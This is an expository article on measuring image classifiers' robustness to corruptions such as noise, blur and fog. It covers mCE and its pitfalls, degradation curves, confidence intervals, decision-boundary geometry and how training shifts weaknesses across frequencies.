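The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, written as a percentage. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each classifier's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of images under impulse noise, averaged over the severity levels, but only 56.5% under brightness changes. An mCE of 100 therefore means that a classifier makes as many errors as AlexNet, not that it mislabels every image. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 corresponds to an average error of about 61%.

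The mCE rewards a low total error, whatever the reason for it. A classifier can improve its score by losing less accuracy under corruption or just by having fewer errors on clean images to begin with. Relative CE tries to isolate the loss by subtracting the clean error at every level:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

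The average over the corruptions is the relative mCE. It is low when a classifier's error rises only slightly above its own clean error, so a bad classifier can score well. The program that answers "bottle" for every image has an mCE of about 129 but a perfect relative mCE of 0, because corruption cannot make it any worse.

A milder version of this appears in *From Code to Field* (2025), which tested classifiers of mango leaf diseases. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 declined more gradually than VGG-16 and Xception as severity rose, but for most corruptions they also had the worst scores at level 1, so their scores had less room to fall.

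For the small frame-by-frame changes of ImageNet-P, the flip rate divides a classifier's flip probability under perturbation $p$ by AlexNet's:

$$\mathrm{FR}^f_p=\frac{\mathrm{FP}^f_p}{\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_p}$$

The mean flip rate (mFR) averages the flip rate over the ten perturbations. A model scores well if its labels stay the same, whether they are right or wrong. The mFR also ignores all but the top label, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added a score that tracks changes in the order of the five most probable labels. Batch normalization improved VGG-19's mFR slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1, but worsened its top-five score from 78.6 to 80.5. The finding that batch normalization made VGG-19 less stable is based on the top-five score.

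### Two classifiers with the same score

None of these scores depends on the order of the error rates across severity levels. The invented example below compares two classifiers with the same clean error on one corruption at five severity levels. All figures are error rates in percent.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
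| Reference model | 43.5 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 395 |
| Model A | 24 | 35 | 45 | 58 | 75 | 87 | 300 |
| Model B | 24 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 95 | 99 | 300 |

Both models have a corruption error of $300/395$, or 75.9%. The relative error is the same ratio after subtracting five times the clean error from each sum. This gives $300-120=180$ for both models and $395-217.5=177.5$ for the reference, so both models have a relative error of 101.4%.

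Model A loses between 10 and 17 points of accuracy at each level. Model B loses only 6 points over the first two levels, then 20 at level 3 and 45 at level 4, where its accuracy is 5%. B is the better choice for a camera that never produces damage beyond level 3, because its average error over those levels is 35%, compared with 46% for A. If the camera often reaches level 4, A is better.

A plant-disease classifier from September 2026 collapsed in this way. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah trained a small network to recognise 12 healthy and diseased states of radish, potato and pointed gourd, then applied five corruptions to its 1,870 test images. Accuracy was 99.57% on clean images and still 97.11% under additive noise at level 2, but it dropped to 67.33% at level 3 and 20.16% at level 5. The average over the five noise levels was 63.37%, which is close to the accuracy at level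 3 but far from the accuracy at the other levels reported here.

Increased brightness did more harm on average, with a mean accuracy of 56.40%. It had already reduced accuracy to 90.21% at level 1, where noise does almost nothing. But at level 5 the order is reversed, with 23.85% for brightness and 20.16% for noise. Anyone who tested only the highest level would name noise as the more harmful corruption, and anyone who averaged the levels would name brightness. (How the levels are spaced affects both answers.)

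Crossing curves are also a problem for scores based on rankings. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) measures robustness by how many places a model gains or loses in the accuracy ranking when noise is added. The argument for this measure depends on accuracy falling in a nearly straight line over the range tested. Models A and B start with equal accuracy, but B is ahead at level 3 and behind at level 4, so the model favoured by the measure would depend on the severity chosen.

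### The record from 2019 to 2026

Hendrycks and Dietterich's first results covered several years of progress in network design. Lower is better in every column:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
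| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose slightly. This is because ResNet-50's error rate was 19.6 points lower than AlexNet's on clean images and about 18 points lower on corrupted ones, so the gap between clean and corrupted error hardly changed (35 points for AlexNet and 37 for ResNet-50). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness "in itself" had barely changed. The last two rows show an exception to this pattern, since DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but scored better in every other column.

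The conclusion about ResNet-50 also depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer scientific questions about images, instead divides corrupted accuracy by the model's own clean accuracy:

$$D=1-\frac{A_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{A_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

On ImageNet-C, AlexNet loses about 63% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 about 49%, a clear improvement. This relative loss is useful for comparing how well classifiers keep their accuracy, while a buyer who wants to know how many more photographs will be mislabelled in bad weather needs the drop in percentage points.

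More recent scores are much lower. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives current scores for ImageNet classifiers, including a ResNet-50 trained with stronger data augmentation and better optimisation. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. The DINO encoders learn from images alone, while PEcore, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP learn from images paired with text, as CLIP does.

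If corruption did not affect a classifier, its mCE would be about 1.29 times its clean error, because mCE divides the classifier's errors by AlexNet's. The last two columns use this factor to split each score into the part due to clean error and the part that corruption adds.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | From clean error | Added by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 31.4 | 45.3 |
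| ResNet-50, newer training | 80.7 | 66.5 | 25.0 | 41.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 84.0 | 53.6 | 20.7 | 32.9 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 | 15.0 | 4.6 |

DINOv3's average error is roughly 15% on corrupted images and 11.6% on clean ones, so its clean error rate accounts for about three quarters of its score. Separating clean error from the error that corruption adds also changes one ranking. PEcore has a lower mCE than DINOv2, but only because it is more accurate on clean images.

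Yang and colleagues propose a method that favours the internal features that change least under corruption. It lowers ConvNeXt-base's mCE further, to 50.7, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points, which the mCE does not measure.

The drop from 76.7 to 19.6 overstates how much better networks have become at handling unfamiliar damage, because the large encoders' training images may include similar damage. The encoders also received images of 448 or 512 pixels a side, compared with 224 for VGG-16. Each score also depends on the linear classifier that the researchers trained on the encoder's features. *MoPET* (2026), a study of medical images, shows how much such added training can matter. Its losses under corruption ranged from 4.5 to 29.9 percentage points, depending on how DINOv3 was adapted.

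Some recent papers give accuracy at particular levels instead. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 53.0% at level 5 for a method that adjusts a network to the images it receives in use. This figure cannot be compared with an mCE, which covers all five levels.

### Accuracy by level on LAION-C

Li and colleagues plotted average accuracy against intensity on ImageNet-C and on LAION-C, the benchmark of artificial distortions. On ImageNet-C, the large models lost little accuracy as intensity rose, and the average across models stayed near or above 60%. On LAION-C, accuracy fell much more sharply, and the gaps between models widened at the higher levels.

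The two benchmarks also rank models differently. Across 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six swaps order from one benchmark to the other.

Averages over LAION-C hide the same variety of shapes as averages over ImageNet-C. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the large vision transformer that Li and colleagues later retrained, before any retraining:

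| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance checkerboard | 99.7 | 98.4 | 95.1 | 90.7 | 56.6 |
| Vertical lines | 79.9 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 19.4 |
| Mosaic | 89.0 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 14.3 | 14.7 |

The checkerboard barely affects accuracy until the last level, where accuracy falls by 34 points. Vertical lines cause a steady decline. With the mosaic, most of the drop happens by level 4, and the curve is flat after that.

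### Floors and ceilings

The mosaic curve flattens at the end because accuracy has fallen to 14%, close to the 6.25% that guessing gives with 16 classes. The flattening therefore does not show that the network has become resistant to stronger mosaics. Model B's curve flattens after level 4 for the same reason. A degradation curve should include a line for chance accuracy, so that readers can tell whether a classifier has stopped getting worse or has little accuracy left to lose.

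Floors also hide differences between classifiers. On LAION-C's Stickers distortion, a ResNet-50, a wide ResNet and two DenseNets all averaged between 6.6% and 7.2% accuracy, too close to show which of the four handles stickers best. If such levels stay in the average, they add nearly the same error to every classifier and make the differences at other levels look smaller. Reporting level 5 separately avoids this. *SwordBench* goes further and leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C, on the grounds that the damage often obscures the object.

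Two classifiers with 99% accuracy at severity levels 1 and 2 may differ greatly in how close they are to failing. Testing both at higher severities until at least one starts to fail can reveal this difference.

### The choice of reference model

The reference classifier determines how much each corruption counts in the mCE, which is an average over corruptions. With AlexNet as the reference, one point of error under changed brightness adds 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one point under impulse noise, because AlexNet makes fewer errors under changed brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" in place of AlexNet, but this is true only for a single corruption, where dividing two classifiers' errors by the same number cannot change their order.

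The weights can change which classifier ranks first. Suppose classifier X mislabels 20% of images under changed brightness and 60% under Gaussian noise, while classifier Y mislabels 30% and 48%. Y has the lower unweighted average error, 39% against 40%. But dividing each error rate by AlexNet's for the same perturbation, 56.5% for brightness and 88.6% for noise, gives X a mean score of 51.6% and Y a mean score of 53.6%, so X ranks first.

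Relative scores are less stable because they divide by a difference that may be small. AlexNet's error rises by 48.8 points under impulse noise but only 17.2 under JPEG compression. One extra point of error therefore adds 2 points to the relative CE for impulse noise and almost 6 for JPEG. SqueezeNet, a small network, had a relative CE of 229 on JPEG, which alone raised its relative mCE from about 110 to 118.

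### Missing error bars

Many tables of corruption results omit the margin of error, even where the differences are small. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error from the choice of images is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. With 5,000 images and an accuracy of 50%, it is 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 1.4 points either way.

*Later Is Better* (2026) uses a test of this size. It compares two schedules for reducing the number of image patches that a vision transformer processes, one of which does more of the reduction in later layers. On 5,000 images with one type of noise at level 5, the later schedule raised one network's accuracy from 50.36% to 50.62% and another's from 53.08% to 55.10%, or by 13 and 101 images.

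Because both schedules label the same images, the comparison should use only the images on which one is right and the other wrong. If there are $m$ of these, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{m}/n$. If $m$ is 500, for example, the standard error is 0.45 points, so the first gain could easily be due to chance, but the second is unlikely to be. Readers need $m$ to calculate the standard error, and they can't work it out from the two accuracy figures alone.

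The number of images in ImageNet-C can also make a score look more precise than it is, because many are versions of the same photograph, and a photograph that is hard to classify at level 2 will probably be hard at level 3. To calculate a confidence interval for an mCE, researchers should draw photographs at random with replacement, keep all 75 damaged versions of each one together, recalculate the score, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results gives the interval. It does not cover variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by training the network more than once.

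Fixing the random seed does not remove this uncertainty either. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that vision-language models often did worse at a low severity than at a higher one. With frosted-glass blur, average accuracy fell most at the lowest of three levels. The paper attributes such reversals to the models rather than to sampling, because each image receives the same damage every time. Repeating the test on those images would give the same result, but a different set of images might still give a different order, especially where the accuracy losses at two levels are close.

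The opposite mistake is to treat a statistically insignificant difference as no difference. *MoPET* compared three encoders on corrupted medical images and found no significant difference between any pair after correcting for multiple comparisons. It concluded from this that the choice of encoder barely affects accuracy on corrupted images. A confidence interval would show whether the data rule out a large difference or are too few to detect one.

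### What to report

A paper that compares classifiers should publish the full table of errors and the degradation curves, with intervals and a line for chance. If it also gives an mCE, it should name the reference model and list that model's errors, so that readers can undo the division. It should report clean accuracy beside every summary score.

The most useful addition is the severity at which accuracy first falls below a fixed threshold $\tau$. If accuracy is $a_s$ at the last level before the crossing and $a_{s+1}$ at the next, a straight line between them gives

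$$s_\tau=s+\frac{a_s-\tau}{a_s-a_{s+1}}$$

For the two invented models, three thresholds give:

| Accuracy threshold | Model A crosses at | Model B crosses at |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 3.6 |

These numbers distinguish the models where the corruption error could not. Which model does better depends on the threshold, so researchers should set it before they see the results, based on how much accuracy the application needs. The plant-disease classifier's accuracy crosses a 90% threshold just after level 1 for increased brightness, at about level 2.2 for noise, and after level 4 for blur and JPEG compression.

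A crossing at level 3.6 means little outside the benchmark, so the paper should convert it to a physical quantity. If the corruption in the example were impulse noise with the pixel shares listed earlier, Model B would fall below 25% accuracy once noise had replaced about 13% of the pixels, and Model A once it had replaced 17%. Interpolation is least reliable where the curve is steepest, which is often where the crossing lies, so a few extra severities are worth testing there. If a curve never crosses the threshold, the entry should be "above 5". If accuracy recovers after the crossing, the paper should report the recovery.

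Averaging the crossings over many corruptions would again hide the worst one. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), which tests models that estimate one measurement from other sensors, instead reports the lowest severity at which any combination of dataset and corruption makes the model no better than a naive predictor. For an image classifier, the equivalent would be the lowest severity at which any corruption pushes accuracy below the threshold, reported with the name of that corruption.

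Researchers should publish the predicted label for every image at every severity level, because a degradation curve shows only the net change. A fall from 760 correct images to 650 may mean that 110 became wrong, or that 150 became wrong and 40 became right. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that stronger corruption did more harm to answers that had been right, but also pushed some wrong answers towards the correct one.

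## Why accuracy falls, and how training moves the weak points

How steeply accuracy falls as a corruption becomes more severe depends on how far the images lie from the decision boundary and how directly the corruption moves them towards it. Training can change both, and it often improves accuracy under one corruption while reducing it under another.

### Distance to the boundary

Gaussian noise is the easiest corruption to analyse because it moves an image by a random amount with the same standard deviation, $\sigma$, in every direction of image space. Suppose a correctly labelled photograph lies at distance $d$ from the boundary, and the boundary is flat nearby. Movement parallel to the boundary cannot change the label, so only movement straight towards it counts. That movement is a single normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier makes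 an error whenever it exceeds $d$. The chance of an error is therefore

$$P(\text{error})=\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relation in reverse, estimating the distance to the boundary from the error rate. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, then $d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. Their example is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ puts the boundary, and so the nearest error, at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far, because the noise moves the image by about 0.1 in each of 3,072 directions at once.

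Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then ran an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts. The predictions were least accurate for a network trained to resist attacks, where the nearest errors were further away than predicted.

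For an individual image, the nearest error can still be much closer than the error rate under noise implies. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", which implies a "poodle" boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found an error at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

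A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Errors are as far away as the theorem allows when the boundary is flat. These distances are measured from the noisy copies, not from the clean photograph.

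The flat-boundary formula can never give an error rate above 50%, because even very strong noise pushes an image across a flat boundary only half the time. But AlexNet mislabels more than 90% of ImageNet photographs under impulse noise. With 1,000 classes, an image has many boundaries around it, and strong noise can push it across any of them.

### Equal errors from different distances

Two new invented classifiers, again called A and B, show how much a single error rate can conceal. Both label every clean image correctly. In A, every image lies at distance 1 from the boundary. In B, 31.7% of the images lie almost on the boundary and the rest are very far away. Their error rates under Gaussian noise, in percent, are:

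| Noise level σ | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 30.9 | 15.9 |

The figures for A are $\Phi(-2)$, $\Phi(-1)$ and $\Phi(-0.5)$. In B, noise of any strength pushes each vulnerable image over the boundary half the time, so the figure is always half of 31.7%, or 15.9%. Someone who tested only clean images and noise at $\sigma=1$ would find the two classifiers equally accurate on both, even though A is much more accurate than B in faint noise and much less accurate in strong noise.

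Applying fresh noise to the same images also distinguishes A from B, without changing the noise level. Each classifier will mislabel about 159 of 1,000 images each time. A will mislabel about 25 images both times, because every image is equally at risk, while B will mislabel about 79 both times, because its failures all come from the same 317 images.

Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network on noise at $\sigma=0.1$ and found that about 40% of the CIFAR-10 test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. The errors therefore extended beyond a handful of fragile images. The risk may still have been very uneven, since an image with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 adds almost nothing to the total.

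### Random noise and chosen changes

Most of a random change to an image does not help change its label, because the change spreads over all $n$ directions of image space. Its component in any one direction is typically only $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 388, so a random change ten times as long as the distance to the decision boundary typically covers only about 1/39 of that distance. An attacker who knows the direction of the boundary can reach it with a change a tenth as long as the random one.

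Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that the chance of a random change crossing a nearby flat boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. To test this, they searched for a small change to each image that altered its label, then tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large. The first three rows below are medians over two-class problems, and the last two are for networks that distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

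| Test images | Dimensions | Attack succeeded (%) | Of those, any random change succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0 | 57.4 |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0 | 40.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1 | 1.4 |

Random changes were far less effective on the large ImageNet pictures, as the theory predicts, but they succeeded more often than they would if the boundary were flat. On CIFAR-10, a random change ten times as long as $d$ would cross a flat boundary only if its component toward the boundary were at least 5.5 standard deviations above average. The chance that any of 2,000 such changes would cross is about 3 in 100,000, yet at least one succeeded on 40.6% of the vulnerable images. Either the attack often missed a nearer boundary, or the boundary bends around the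 image so that many directions lead to it, but the experiment does not show which.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which adding dimensions does not make random noise less likely to change the label. This happens when the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimensions increase, as it does for the vulnerable images of classifier B.

This geometry also limits how much training on noise can help against attacks. By the flat-boundary formula, cutting the error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.31. Ford and colleagues found that noise training improved resistance to attacks, though less than training on attacks did. Sutton and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, noise training made little difference to resistance and considerably reduced accuracy. Both results are compatible with a small shift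 in the boundary, which one test may detect and another may not.

Training against attacks can also make a network less accurate under noise. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained against attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It resisted small attacks well, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to convert grey pixels to black or white, which removes small changes but leaves a decision boundary that is far from flat.

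### Comparing models' sensitive directions

Two models may be sensitive to different image changes even though random noise affects them about equally. An image with 150,528 values can change in too many directions to test each one. In *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the pair of small changes that best distinguishes a set of models by their sensitivity.

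They measure the sensitivity of a model to a small change $\epsilon$ by how much its output moves. If the matrix $J$ records how each output number responds to each pixel, the sensitivity is

$$s(\epsilon)=\|J\epsilon\|=\sqrt{\epsilon^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\epsilon}$$

For models $1,\dots,N$, the principal distortions are the two changes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ for which the log ratio

$$\log\frac{s_k(\epsilon_1)}{s_k(\epsilon_2)}$$

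varies most from model to model. Suppose the first change moves one network's output by 4 units and the second moves it by 1, while a second network has these figures the other way round. The log ratios are 1.39 and −1.39, so the pair separates the networks well. Two random noise patterns might move every output by about 2 units, giving log ratios of 0 for both. Using a ratio also allows for models with different output scales, because multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten leaves it unchanged.

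Feather and colleagues first tried the method on four models of early processing in the primate visual system, from a simple version to a full one. The log ratios were widely spread for the principal distortions but not for random ones. They then applied the method to deep networks and found distortions that revealed differences in architecture and training, including between standard networks and versions trained to resist attacks.

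Whether a network makes an error depends on both its sensitivity and how far the correct label leads its nearest rival. The distance to the boundary in a given direction is roughly that lead divided by the rate at which it shrinks, so a very sensitive network can still keep the right label if the lead is large. The calculation also holds only for small changes to one photograph, and the search is designed to find distortions on which the models disagree. Two models that differ greatly along their principal distortions may still respond to fog in the same way. Comparing their failures therefore requires a further step, such as strengthening the distortions until labels change and counting the errors.

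### Coarse and fine detail

We can also group directions by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up the gradual changes across a picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies make up edges and fine texture. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it is strongest relative to the photograph at high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

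Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested sensitivity to each frequency separately. They added a single wave pattern $U_{i,j}$ of fixed strength $v$ to every test image $X$,

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and recorded the error rate. Repeating this for each pattern gives a map of the frequencies at which a network is weak. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to everything except the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise or on attacks greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest.

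The same trade-off appeared under ordinary corruptions. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the five severity levels, on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image alterations that its developers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast steps because CIFAR-10-C includes those corruptions.

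| Images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Attacks | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| All corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Noise training raised average accuracy by more than 5 points but made the network much worse at labelling foggy or low-contrast pictures. The damage grew with severity. In tests by Ford and colleagues, noise training lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 90.5% at the mildest level of contrast reduction, and from 85.7% to 19.4% at the most severe.

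The network trained on attacks is also a real example of how the choice of reference model can affect mCE. Its average accuracy was higher than the ordinary network's, but with the ordinary network as the reference, its mCE was 108, worse than the reference's own 100. It lost accuracy mainly where the ordinary network made few errors, so dividing by the ordinary network's error rates magnified those losses. Under changed brightness, for example, its error rate was 13.0%, about 2.6 times the ordinary network's 5.1%.

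Training on noise may change many things besides a network's use of frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore also put a filter in front of the network to control directly which frequencies reached it. On ImageNet, a filter that removed fine detail lowered accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 40.3% and raised it under frosted-glass blur from 41.9% to 60.0%. A filter that removed the coarsest patterns had the opposite effect, raising accuracy in fog to 64.6% and lowering it under frosted-glass blur to 34.6%. These results are better evidence for the frequency account than the training results alone.

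Networks can also classify images from coarse or fine detail alone. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs, accuracy exceeded 30% on pictures reduced to blobs of colour and reached 50% on pictures containing only fine detail that people could barely see. Ordinary training rewards any clue that predicts the label, including clues that a little noise will destroy.

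Frequency alone does not explain which corruptions training helps with. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. Training on the noise lowered accuracy on foggy test images at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at level 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at level 5. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but cannot easily ignore low ones, because those carry most of the picture. A frequency spectrum also leaves out how the waves line up, so noise and fog can have the same spectrum and look quite different.

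Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A frequency map made for one network therefore does not reliably show where another is weak, even if both have the same accuracy.

### Which training carries over to which test

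The benefit of training on a corruption can be narrow. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise and tested it on the Gaussian noise of ImageNet-C. The training raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% when they generated the test noise in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the downloadable images, which are lightly compressed. At level 5, the noise-trained network scored 57% on the images generated in memory and 10% on the compressed ones, although a person can hardly see the difference.

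Geirhos and colleagues found no transfer between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. They also trained networks for twice as long on equal shares of uniform noise and one other distortion. These networks did better, but so did a network trained that long on uniform noise alone, so much of the gain may have come from the extra training. Adding a second distortion brought no general benefit.

The frequency account doesn't explain the lack of transfer between the two noises, because both alter pixels independently and so spread their energy over all frequencies. Yin and colleagues did find transfer from Gaussian noise to impulse noise, which closely resembles salt-and-pepper noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised ImageNet accuracy under impulse noise from 42.1% to 67.9%. Noise strength may partly explain the difference. Geirhos and colleagues used salt-and-pepper noise that replaced up to 95%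 of the pixels, while the impulse-noise settings listed earlier stop at 27%. This is a guess, because no experiment here varies the strength and the type of noise separately.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) proposed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that training images help to the extent that some of them resemble images with the test corruption. In a small experiment, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 images altered in various ways, none of them a blur, and tested the networks on motion blur. Colour changes did not help, but shifts and other geometric changes did. The training method overlaid altered copies of each picture, and overlaying shifted copies makes a picture look blurred.

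To measure resemblance, they passed images through a trained network before and after an alteration $t$ and averaged the change in its last hidden layer, which gives a vector $f(t)$. The distance between a training method $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is then that of the single closest training alteration in a large sample $\mathbb{A}$:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\|$$

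They use the minimum because a few similar training examples are enough to keep errors low. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

Mintun and colleagues then took nine basic alterations and trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies so much between photographs. For AutoAugment, distance also failed to predict the error on fog.

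If resemblance matters, methods that do well on ImageNet-C should do less well on corruptions unlike it. To test this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with standard training would find the new test about as hard as the old one. Error rates for ResNet-50, in percent, were:

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Share of improvement kept |
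|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

The last column compares each method's improvement over standard training on the two tests. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix were almost equal on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix improved on standard training by 4.2 points and Patch Gaussian by 1.1. Methods with similar accuracy on one set of corruptions can therefore differ on another.

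Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new test was harder for all good networks by testing five that owe their robustness mainly to something other than data augmentation, such as a different architecture or more training data. Their error rates did not rise consistently. For example, the error rate of a small vision transformer fell from 44.5% to 41.1%, while that of a network trained on a very large set of weakly labelled photographs rose from 38.1% to 39.2%.

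Resemblance does not explain all the results in the table. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the styles of other pictures to make texture a less useful clue. Its images look unlike the corruptions in either test, yet training on them helped with the first test and lost most of its advantage on the second. The distance measure also places one of the new noises far from impulse noise, although the two are similar in concept and training methods that helped with impulse noise also helped with the new one. And because the measure is computed from a network's own features, a short distance shows that the network represents two alterations similarly but does not explain why.

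Training a network on the same corruption used in testing still leaves errors. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.15$. It labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise. A mismatch between training and test corruption cannot explain those errors.

### How the change grows inside the network

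A classifier processes an image through many layers, and each layer may enlarge or reduce the effect of a corruption. Yang and colleagues found that features that stay nearly constant under corruption are rarer in deeper layers. This happened under both Gaussian noise and fog, even though they affect very different frequencies.

Batch normalization is one of the steps that could enlarge a change. It takes the value $x_{ij}$ of feature $j$ for image $i$ and rescales it using the mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ of that feature over a batch of images:

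$$\hat{x}_{ij}=\frac{x_{ij}-m_j}{s_j}$$

This keeps the signals in a convenient range and makes deep networks easier to train. But if a feature varies little over the batch, $s_j$ is small, and dividing by it magnifies small differences.

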